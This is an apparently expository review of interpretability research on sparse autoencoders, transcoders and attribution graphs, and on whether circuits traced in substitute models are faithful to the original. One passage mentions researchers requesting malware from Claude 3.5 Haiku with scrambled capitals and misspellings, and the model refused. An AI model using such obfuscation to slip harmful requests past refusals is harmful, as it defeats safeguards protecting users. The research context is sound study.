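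Training chooses W_e, b_e, D and b to make this loss small over many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes most entries of z to 0 on any given input, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training could reduce the second term without making z sparser, by shrinking z and lengthening the columns of D to match, so Marks and colleagues, like many others, keep every column at length 1.

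The penalty has a side effect, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. It makes the active features weaker than they should be. Two common designs avoid this:

- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest feature activations on each input and sets the rest to 0.
- A JumpReLU SAE sets a feature to 0 if its value is below a threshold learned for that feature, and otherwise leaves the value unchanged.

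### Why an edit should keep the error

The SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose an activation is h = (3.2, 2.1, 0.5), the bias b is zero, and two features are active. One has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 3, and the other has direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 2. The SAE reconstructs h as (3, 2, 0), which leaves an error of e = (0.2, 0.1, 0.5).

To test the first feature, a researcher sets its activation to 0 and passes the edited activation on to the later layers. One option is to pass on only what the decoder builds from the edited list z′. The better option adds the error back:

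h′ = b + D z′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

Suppose the later layers compute the logit difference as the first entry plus twice the third.

| What the later layers receive | Activation | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3.2, 2.1, 0.5) | 4.2 |
| First feature removed, error kept | (0.2, 2.1, 0.5) | 1.2 |
| Reconstruction with no edit | (3, 2, 0) | 3.0 |
| First feature removed, error dropped | (0, 2, 0) | 0 |

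With the error kept, removing the feature lowers the logit difference by 3.0, exactly the feature's contribution. Dropping the error as well lowers it by 4.2, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the whole logit difference depends on this feature. The extra 1.2 comes from information that the SAE did not reconstruct. The error makes up only 2% of the activation's squared length here, but it lies in a direction to which the later layers are highly sensitive.

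In this example we could run the model on the unedited reconstruction and subtract the 1.2. In a real model the later layers are nonlinear, so the effect of leaving out the reconstruction error can interact with the effect of the edit, and subtraction may not separate them.

Even when the error is kept, the edited activation still has 0.2 along the first feature's direction, so some of the same information may remain. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that the edited activation may be unlike any the model normally produces. They recommend comparing the edit with others of the same size and checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

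### Finding a circuit made of features

Marks and colleagues built a method for finding circuits on this decomposition. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and tested the method on subject-verb agreement. It works as follows:

1. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the behaviour, such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
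2. Run the model on both prompts and split each activation into SAE features and an error. Every feature at every token position becomes a possible node of the circuit, and so does every error.
3. Estimate how much the measure would change if each node took its value from the other prompt.
4. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. Do the same for the connections between nodes, with a separate threshold.
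5. Test the resulting circuit by ablation on new prompts.

Step 3 uses an estimate because patching every feature separately would take far too many runs. The simplest estimate, called attribution patching, multiplies the change in a node's activation a by the slope of the measure m:

estimated effect = (∂m/∂a) × (a_other − a_original)

Suppose a feature for singular nouns has an activation of 4 on "The teacher" and 1 on "The teachers", and the slope is −0.3. Replacing 4 with 1 should move the model towards "are" by an estimated −0.3 × (1 − 4) = 0.9. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the nodes.

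The estimate fails if the slope changes between the two values. If increasing the activation beyond 2 has no further effect on later layers, the slope at 4 is zero and so is the estimate, even though lowering the activation to 1 has an effect. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the two values. If the slope is −1 below 2 and 0 above it, ten evenly spaced points starting from 1 give an average of −0.4 and an estimate of 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too small in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

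The errors are also nodes, because they too can affect the output. In these SAEs, they accounted for 1–15% of the variance of the activations. An error node in the finished circuit marks a place where something the SAE has not broken down into features affects the output.

For the ablation tests, the team replaced nodes with their average values and measured:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

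Here, m(C) is the average measure with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M) is its value for the full model, and m(∅) is its value with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1. To test completeness, they ablated the circuit instead and calculated the same score for the rest of the model, which should be 0 if the circuit is complete. In the faithfulness test, they left the first two layers intact because features there tend to respond to particular words that might not occur in the new prompts.

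### Are feature circuits smaller than neuron circuits?

The agreement prompts ranged from "The parents" to longer ones like "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with a noun several words back. On average, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. Crowdworkers also rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons.

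But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with neuron circuits is unfair, because the feature circuits include error nodes. Each error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes of the MLP and attention layers did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

The circuit the team studied in detail also explains less than the averages suggest. It covers subject-verb agreement across a clause like "that the managers like", and the team limited it to 86 nodes so they could label them by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the clause and help carry the subject's number to its end. This account is clear and plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour depends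 on nodes outside the circuit.

Another weakness of the comparison with neurons is that Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation, including the entries of an MLP's output. The values inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear function, are a more natural choice because the function acts on each one separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits made of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries. When effects were estimated with integrated gradients, the inner-neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. With a different estimation method, about 200 inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

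*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits made of features with circuits made of inner neurons on six tasks in Gemma 2 2B. The feature circuits averaged 226 features, and the neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons. Removing either kind of circuit did similar damage to its own task, and both kinds were about equally specific to that task. Much of the difference in size follows from how the researchers built the circuits. For each prompt, they took the top 10% of the available units, and about 240,000 neurons were available but only 10,700 to 31,100 features had a nonzero score on a typical prompt. The result shows that a few hundred features can be enough, but it doesn't show that the neuron circuits needed to be ten times larger.

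The case for features therefore rests more on whether people can interpret them than on the size of the circuits. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret, because their ablation tests had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the behaviour. Ablation tests of connections between SAE features are less common, and Marks and colleagues ablated only nodes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) adds such a test for a task about whether sentences are grammatical, and reports that a small set of connections governs the model's predictions.

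### Removing an unwanted signal from a classifier

If people can interpret features correctly, they should be able to predict what removing them will do. Marks and colleagues tested this with a classifier that labels short biographies as those of professors or nurses. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so it could do equally well by detecting gender.

They then found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier's decisions and inspected the texts on which each feature was active. They removed 55 features that they judged irrelevant to a person's profession, such as one that promotes words associated with women. They measured the result on a set of biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

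| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignored gender would match it 50% of the time, so removing the features eliminated nearly all of the unwanted signal. The researchers chose which features to remove without using the balanced set. They could not interpret enough neurons to choose those by hand, so they used the balanced set to select them, and the result was still much worse. These were again neurons in the broad sense, so inner neurons might have done better.

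This is good evidence that the researchers' descriptions were accurate enough to predict the effect of an edit, but weaker evidence about the classifier's mechanism. A set of 55 features can contain the gender signal even if some of the descriptions are wrong, and the test doesn't measure how the features influence one another.

### Larger models with fewer dictionaries

Marks and colleagues' method needs three SAEs per layer, which takes a lot of compute for larger models. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes training two SAEs and a transcoder (a sparse network that imitates a layer's computation) for each of Gemma 1 2B's 18 layers, a total of 54 networks. Public releases have reduced the need for such training. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

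A project on Gemma 2 9B needed far fewer SAEs, placing them on the residual stream at only four depths, about ten layers apart. The researchers trained a mask that keeps or ablates each feature at each position, to match the model's logit difference using as few features as possible. Unlike scoring features separately, this method can account for how features work together. One of the resulting circuits had fewer than 20 features and reached 95% faithfulness.

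The team also left out the error nodes. Including them makes a worse SAE look better, because it leaves more information in its errors and the circuit then needs fewer features to reach the same faithfulness. Without error nodes, all the task information that passes through the four points has to be in the features.

The number is small partly because the team used mean ablation, which preserves anything that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that the text is Python code, so the circuit doesn't have to include it. The four SAEs show what information the model has at four depths but not how the layers between them compute it. And because training rewards the mask for matching the model's output, the mask could select features that produce the right answer but aren't the ones the model relies on. To check this, the team removed a 55-node agreement circuit from the full model, and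 the model no longer preferred the right verb.

The most persuasive evidence came from using the circuit to predict a mistake by the unmodified model. In one task, a Python program looks up a key in a dictionary, and the model has to predict either the stored value or an error message. The circuit relied on features that are active on repeated tokens, which suggested that a repeated key could lead the model to predict a value even when the key wasn't in the dictionary. The team tested this with a program that repeated the name "Ethan" even though the lookup would fail, and the model did not predict the error. This single example can't rule out other explanations for the mistake.

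### Predicting which heads belong to a circuit

In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) instead used SAEs to recover the heads in a known circuit without any ablation. For name completion, their positive examples were ordinary prompts, and their negative examples replaced the repeated name with a third one, so neither of the first two names was the obvious answer.

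They trained a small SAE on the outputs of the attention heads for just ten examples. For each head on each example, they recorded only the most active feature. A head scores highly if it uses different features on the positive examples:

score = features used only on positive examples / all features used

Suppose a head's top feature is 4, 9 or 17 on the positive examples and 4 or 30 on the negative ones. Features 9 and 17 occur only on positive examples, and the head uses four features in all, so its score is 2/4 = 0.5.

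O'Neill and Bui tested the method on name completion, completing a range of years and filling in the documentation of a Python function. In all three tasks, it ranked the heads of the known circuit above other heads more reliably than three existing search methods did. It also ranked connections better than they did, except in the documentation task. The whole process took less than 15 seconds for GPT-2 Small.

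However, the known circuits came from earlier analysis by people. For name completion, the reference was Wang and colleagues' list of heads, which is incomplete by their own test. A method would score lower for finding a real member of the circuit that the list omits, and head 11.6 may be one.

The score is also only evidence that a head carries relevant information, since a head could score well even if no later component used its output. O'Neill and Bui count features without interpreting them, so their method lists heads without describing what they do.

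### What the induction heads pass on

The induction heads send the S-inhibition heads a signal about the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues had left open how the signal represents that position. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used features to answer this question in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

The team trained an SAE on each attention layer of GPT-2 Small, using the outputs of its 12 heads joined end to end. A feature's direction therefore consists of 12 slices, one for each head, and the relative length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes to the feature:

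share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d_1‖ + … + ‖d_12‖)

They then removed the features of layer 5 one at a time at the second "John", leaving the reconstruction error in place. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one of 100 prompts. According to *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis*, a longer account of the same work, only three of them lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed, and removing the error had little effect.

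All three features are active on repeated words. Two respond when the word's earlier occurrence came just before "and", and the third responds when it came just after. The features come mainly from induction head 5.5, whose attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases. Kissane and colleagues therefore proposed that the signal depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and".

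They tested this idea without the SAE. In two experiments, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. On their scale, 100% is the original logit difference and 0% is the value after zero ablation.

| Change to the prompt | Is the repeated name on the same side of "and"? | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the start and extra text between the two mentions | yes | 93% |
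| "alongside" in place of "and" | there is no "and" | 43% |

Changing one word did much more damage than changing the names and both distances. This corrects Wang and colleagues' interpretation of their experiment. They found that a longer opening had no effect, so the signal seemed to be the distance between the two mentions. But a longer opening changes neither that distance nor which side of "and" each name is on, so their experiment could not distinguish the two explanations.

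Kissane and colleagues go too far in suggesting that only position relative to "and" matters. The 43% is consistent with other cues playing a role, and the model may treat "alongside" somewhat like "and". Part of that 43% could also come from constants that zero ablation removes.

The features also show what later heads do with the signal. If we write the activations behind a name mover's query and key as sums of features plus errors, its attention score becomes a sum of terms from pairs of features, plus terms involving the errors. The team did this for the route from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in the scores for the second name in the sentence. The error terms together explained about 15%.

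In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", these pairs reduce the name mover's attention to "John", the wrong name, as the term "S-inhibition" suggests. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary", they instead increase its attention to "Mary", the right name. The same head therefore seems to affect the name mover differently depending on which name comes first.

In a circuit made of attention heads, path patching can confirm that the connection from head 5.5 to head 8.6 matters. Sparse autoencoder features add the hypothesis that this connection carries information about whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". Researchers can test this hypothesis by changing "and" or by moving the names without changing their order.

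Features can also show that a head has more than one role. Two groups of features from head 10.2, a backup name mover, suggested that it also copies digits and completes web addresses. Ablating it on prompts for each task, again without an SAE, hurt performance more than ablating any other head in layer 10. Kissane and colleagues inspected ten features per head and estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have more than one role.

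### Where the feature description runs out

The team could not extend this description to the whole name-completion circuit. Replacing the attention output with its SAE reconstruction barely changed the average logit difference in each of layers 1 to 6, but lowered it noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. In layers 9 to 11, where the name movers are, it raised the logit difference but changed the model's other predictions a good deal. The SAEs therefore lose important information in the layers that contain the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

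One possible reason is that the middle layers use general features, such as "this word is a repeat", while later layers use a separate feature for each name. Any one name is rare in the training text, so an SAE has few chances to learn that name's feature.

Li and Subramani's results for name completion in Gemma 2 2B fit this explanation. The model still got every answer right after they removed the 256 features that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. But when they removed the top 10% of features for each prompt separately, the log probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

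The comparison is uneven because 10% of the scored features is at least 1,000, about four times the size of the shared set. The explanation of the shared features is also doubtful. The method scores a feature only if its activation differs between two prompts with the same template, so a feature that represented only the template should not have been selected. The shared features may instead do something that other features can do in their place. Still, if the circuit does use different features for different names, a single list of features can't describe its later half for every prompt.

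## What does a circuit traced through a substitute model show about the original?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one point in a model. With one SAE before an MLP layer and another after it, a researcher has features on both sides but still doesn't know how the layer turns one set into the other. Suppose the earlier SAE has a feature for Polish surnames with activation *a* and another feature with activation *b*, and a neuron in the MLP computes ReLU(a + b − 3). On a prompt where *b* is 4, each extra unit of *a* adds 1 to the neuron's output. On a prompt where *b* is 0 and *a* is 1, a small increase in *a* adds nothing. Patching would suggest a strong link on the first prompt and none on the second, and neither result describes the layer in general. The problem is much worse in a real MLP, because a typical SAE feature involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

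Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the MLP with a substitute that is easier to read. They then have to show that the original model uses the same circuit they found in the substitute.

### Reading a link from the weights

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a transcoder as the substitute. It takes the MLP's input x and tries to predict the MLP's output from a few active features:

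z = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

TC(x) = W_d z + b_d

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ z_i

The formulas are almost the same as for an SAE, but training compares the result with the MLP's output instead of with x. Each feature has an encoder vector, e, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, d, which it adds to the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation, feature i in an earlier layer directly adds this much to the input of feature j in a later layer at the same token:

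contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Suppose d_i is (2, 1) and e_j is (1, −0.5), so their dot product is 1.5. The contribution is 4.5 on a prompt where feature i has an activation of 3, and 1.5 where it has an activation of 1. The dot product comes from the weights, so it is the same for every input, unlike the link between two SAE features. When an attention head carries the information from another token, the contribution also depends on the head's weights and on how much the head attends to that token.

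Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which words would activate it directly. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the top results were word endings such as "kowski" and "chenko", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames. To test how much such information reveals, Dunefsky and colleagues chose features at random and tried to work out what they respond to without looking at any text. From the links to one feature in layer 8, they guessed that it responds to semicolons in citations, and the texts that activated it most did include such citations.

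Transcoders seem to lose little quality compared with SAEs. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing one MLP with a transcoder damaged the model's predictions no more than using an SAE of similar sparsity did. In a blind comparison, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

### Predicting a later year

Dunefsky and colleagues then examined a circuit in GPT-2 Small that Hanna and colleagues had already studied. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", the model should predict a number greater than 37. Hanna and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important to the circuit and examined it neuron by neuron.

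The transcoder circuit confirmed that information about the year passes mainly through attention head 9.1 to features in layer 10. It also revealed that the three features whose activations varied most across 100 prompts of this type each respond to a particular range of years, raising the logits of later years and lowering those of earlier ones. A handful of such features recovered most of the model's performance, while the same number of neurons recovered less.

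This advantage held only up to 23 features. The 24th raised the logits of all two-digit numbers about equally, and adding it made performance drop sharply. Even the whole transcoder did not match the original MLP. The comparison with neurons may also favor the transcoder, because the researchers set everything outside the chosen group to zero. Zero is the normal value for most transcoder features on any given input, but not for most neurons. The result is good evidence that a few range features can approximate the MLP on this task, but weaker evidence that the MLP itself uses those ranges.

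### Replacing every MLP at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extend the idea to a whole model. Their substitute is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The CLT's approximation of the MLP output in layer ℓ is:

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) z_1 + W_(2→ℓ) z_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) z_ℓ

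Here, z_k contains the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) contains what those features write to layer ℓ. This design shortens circuits in which several consecutive layers strengthen the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these Copenhagen features into features in the first layer.

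The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When the team replaced all the MLPs with it and let attention run normally, the substitute model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, since the team kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The mismatches occurred because the substitute's errors in each layer change what later layers receive.

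The team therefore traces circuits in a second substitute, which it adapts to a single prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, the divisors in its normalising steps, and the CLT's error at every layer and token.
2. Build a model from the CLT in which the attention patterns and divisors stay at their recorded values and the errors are added back as constants.
3. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error contributes to each later feature and to the output logits.
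4. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

This substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The added errors would make up for a shortfall of any size in the CLT, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is good.

Step 3 produces an attribution graph. With attention and normalisation held fixed, the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming connections. To decide what to remove in step 4, the team converts the strengths of each node's incoming connections into shares and multiplies these along every path to the output. If 60% of a logit's input comes from feature F, and half of F's input comes from feature G, then G has an influence of 0.3 on the logit through F. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the explained behaviour by about 20%.

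A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a much smaller diagram of the parts they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these final diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

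### When the graph misses the main step

Because attention is held fixed, a graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why it moves. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it came after "Aunt", which is how an induction head works.

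The name-completion circuit would have the same problem. Its S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention could connect "Mary" to the answer without explaining why the model copied "Mary" and not "John". Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless", though they don't say what share of prompts it affected.

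The CLT's errors can also hide a mechanism. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for malware, using scrambled capitals and misspellings in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace the source of the refusal.

### Testing the graph in the original model

A graph describes the substitute model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by changing features in the original. They choose a new activation for a feature, calculate how it would change the CLT's output, and apply that change to the original model's MLP outputs over a range of layers. If the graph is right, later features and the model's output should change as the graph predicts.

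In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit of the answer and its approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. Only the last digit changed, as we would expect if the paths are separate, and the new digit is the one the model would get by adding 9 to 9. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, rather than the 92 we would expect from adding 6 to 6. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

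In a broader test on 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in each graph and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Some of this agreement is built in, because holding attention fixed during the tests nearly guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on another will match the graph. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether effects continue correctly through further features, so that a change to A alters B, which then alters C.

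When the researchers made the same change in the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. The individual case studies may look more successful partly because the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect and often set features to negative multiples of their normal values. Such tests give better evidence that a feature pushes towards an answer than of how much it normally contributes.

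### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

One of the best-known attribution graphs comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". As *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) summarises it, the model reached this answer through an internal representation of Texas, and replacing that representation with one of California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

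As with replacing "spider" with "ant", the new answer supports the second step of the circuit, from the state to its capital. The first step, from Dallas to Texas, needs a separate test because the researchers put California in directly. The model could also have a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin that the replacement outweighed.

Zahedi and colleagues tested the same two-step claim without a transcoder, on the open model Gemma 3 4B. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words it generally makes the model more likely to say. At the position of "Dallas", "Texas" was among the lens's top five words from layer 6, although the top word was still "Dallas". They then removed the activation's component along the lens direction for "Texas" and added four times as much along the direction for "California". Doing this at layer 21 changed the answer from "Austin"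 (92% probability) to "Sacramento" (89%).

They repeated the test with other American cities, using only the 25 of 46 prompts that the model answered correctly. Replacing the state at the city's position made the model answer with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs, as often as copying the entire activation from a prompt about a city in the new state. Replacing the city in the same way worked in only 65% of pairs, and random changes of the same size never worked. The model's mistakes also fit a two-step process, since it often answered with the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

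The location of the edit mattered. "Texas" also became readable at the last token, from layer 23, but replacing states there gave the new capital in at most 8% of pairs. On the Dallas prompt, the model answered "California" instead. The model therefore appears to use only the copy of "Texas" at "Dallas" to find the capital.

The results for cities outside the United States are harder to interpret. At the last token, the capital usually became readable no later than the country, which suggests that the model may have memorised which capital goes with each city. Yet replacing the country at the city's position still gave the new country's capital in 98% of pairs. One explanation is that the model works out the capital at the city's position and then passes on both the country and the capital. Another is that the model can use the country when a researcher intervenes, but normally recalls the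 capital directly from the city. A successful replacement doesn't rule out the second explanation, for American cities or for others.

The two methods find their directions in very different ways, one by imitating MLPs and the other by averaging effects on the output, so the intermediate state is less likely to be an artefact of either. The lens test supports the general claim that language models can answer such questions in two steps. But because the experiments used different models, it can't confirm the particular features and connections in the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

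### The same answer by a different route

A substitute can match the original perfectly and still compute the answer differently. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a small network that the researchers built by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer computes four intermediate values:

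e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, one value in each pair of intermediates is 1, so i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure to be sparse, it used no features in the second layer. Instead, four features in the first layer detected the four input combinations for which i is 1 and wrote that value directly to the second layer's output.

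An intervention distinguishes the two. Suppose both pairs differ and we set e, f, g and h to 0 before they reach the second layer. In the original, i falls from 1 to 0, but in the CLT it stays at 1 because the CLT's first-layer features have already supplied the answer. A graph based on this CLT would show the inputs acting directly on the answer and miss the intermediate step.

The training penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the norm of everything a feature writes, concatenated across layers into one vector. Writing equally strongly to four layers only doubles that norm compared with writing to one, whereas four separate features would each incur their own penalty. An early feature that writes the final result can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features that computes it step by step.

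Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers in this way, but they can still compute a layer's output differently from the original. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives, using two neurons per number. Suppose the input (3, −4) is very common. One feature for each number would need activations of 3 and 4, for a total of 7 under the usual penalty. A single feature that activates on this input and writes in the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs an activation of only 5, and it produces the correct output, (3, 4), without computing an absolute value.

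These examples also show that a substitute's output is not enough to validate it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a transcoder-based substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same token as the original on 98.7% of the study's task prompts. The paper concludes that the quality of the substitute does not explain why one type of circuit was missing at that scale. That conclusion is too strong, because the CLT for the hand-built network matched its output on every input and was still missing a step.

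### Does this happen in language models?

The evidence from real models is less direct. The researchers who built the network by hand also trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, as they report in a longer account on the forum LessWrong. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders were about equally active throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the CLT's graphs came from the first two layers. We would expect this if CLTs skip steps. But a CLT is also meant to represent a repeated feature once, at the earliest layer where it appears, so a faithful CLT might show some of the same pattern.

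The team's most detailed example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them in the original model changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". In an invented licence, suppressing them shifted the predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing". The CLT graph had no equivalent features, and judging by that graph, the model seemed only to be recalling the text.

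The effect on "sell" is good evidence that the model uses something like these verb features. But the researchers accept that they can't be certain which graph is right, because nobody knows the true circuit. One commenter objected that the example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The team replied that their theory predicts missing features in the middle layers, and that they were working on more cases.

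Ameisen and colleagues had already acknowledged the risk. In their Copenhagen example, the graph made with per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, and the graph made with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) did not. If the original model does the same, they write, the CLT is unfaithful there. However, their tests don't show that per-layer transcoders are more faithful overall. When they changed a feature, the direction of the effects matched the original model about equally well with either kind of transcoder, and over several layers the errors grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer substitute.

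The solution is also unclear. The team would prefer to apply a separate penalty to what a feature writes to each layer, so that writing to many layers at once no longer earns a smaller penalty. The team had not tested this, and a commenter who had tried it on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

Another commenter argued that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested giving the hand-built network inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers agreed that this would be a useful test but said that two mechanisms could pass it and still differ, just as repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school give the same product. That difference may not matter to someone who only wants to predict a model's answers. But a circuit hypothesis is a claim about the model's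 intermediate steps, so testing it requires changing one of those steps in the original model.

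## Are sparse autoencoder features the variables the model itself uses?

Editing an SAE feature in the original model can change the model's answer, but this doesn't show that the model normally computes with that feature. An SAE's training loss doesn't account for how later layers use the activations, so the SAE may divide up the information differently from the model. Researchers have no list of the true variables to compare the features with, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

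### What the reconstruction leaves out

Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. Another team investigated why in Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate".

The faithfulness score was often extreme on prompts where the model barely preferred either verb, because its denominator was close to zero. Keeping only the third of prompts on which the model was confident lowered the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the others.

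When the team then replaced the errors at the last token with their averages in every layer except the last two, faithfulness fell to 0.13. Next, they kept the errors ablated but restored some features in later layers to their original values.

| Features restored | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The top feature in layer 18, which represents a plural subject | no improvement |
| The top 25 features in layer 18 | about 0.6 |
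| The top 25 features in layers 18 and 19 | about 0.75 to 0.9 |
| As few as three features from layers 16 to 21 | about 1 |

So the errors seem to help produce a small group of later features that the model needs to choose the verb. But a restored feature already reflects whatever the errors contributed to it, so the experiment doesn't show what the errors contained. The errors may also affect the answer without going through these features. Restoring features never made up for ablating the error in the last layer.

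The team suspected that the model builds some features gradually over several layers and an SAE trained on one layer can't detect a half-built feature. A simpler explanation is that the SAEs failed to learn some features, but the team thought this would be odd because agreement is so common in text and about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same thing. Either way, the SAE features in the middle layers don't include all the variables the model uses there.

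Even when features are available, the connections between them may explain little. In a project described on the forum LessWrong, a researcher named David tried to explain GPT-2 Small's predictions on five prompts, one connection at a time, with Marks and colleagues' method. For each prompt, he found the feature with the largest estimated effect on the prediction and checked which tokens it promoted.

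| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | capitalised transition words |
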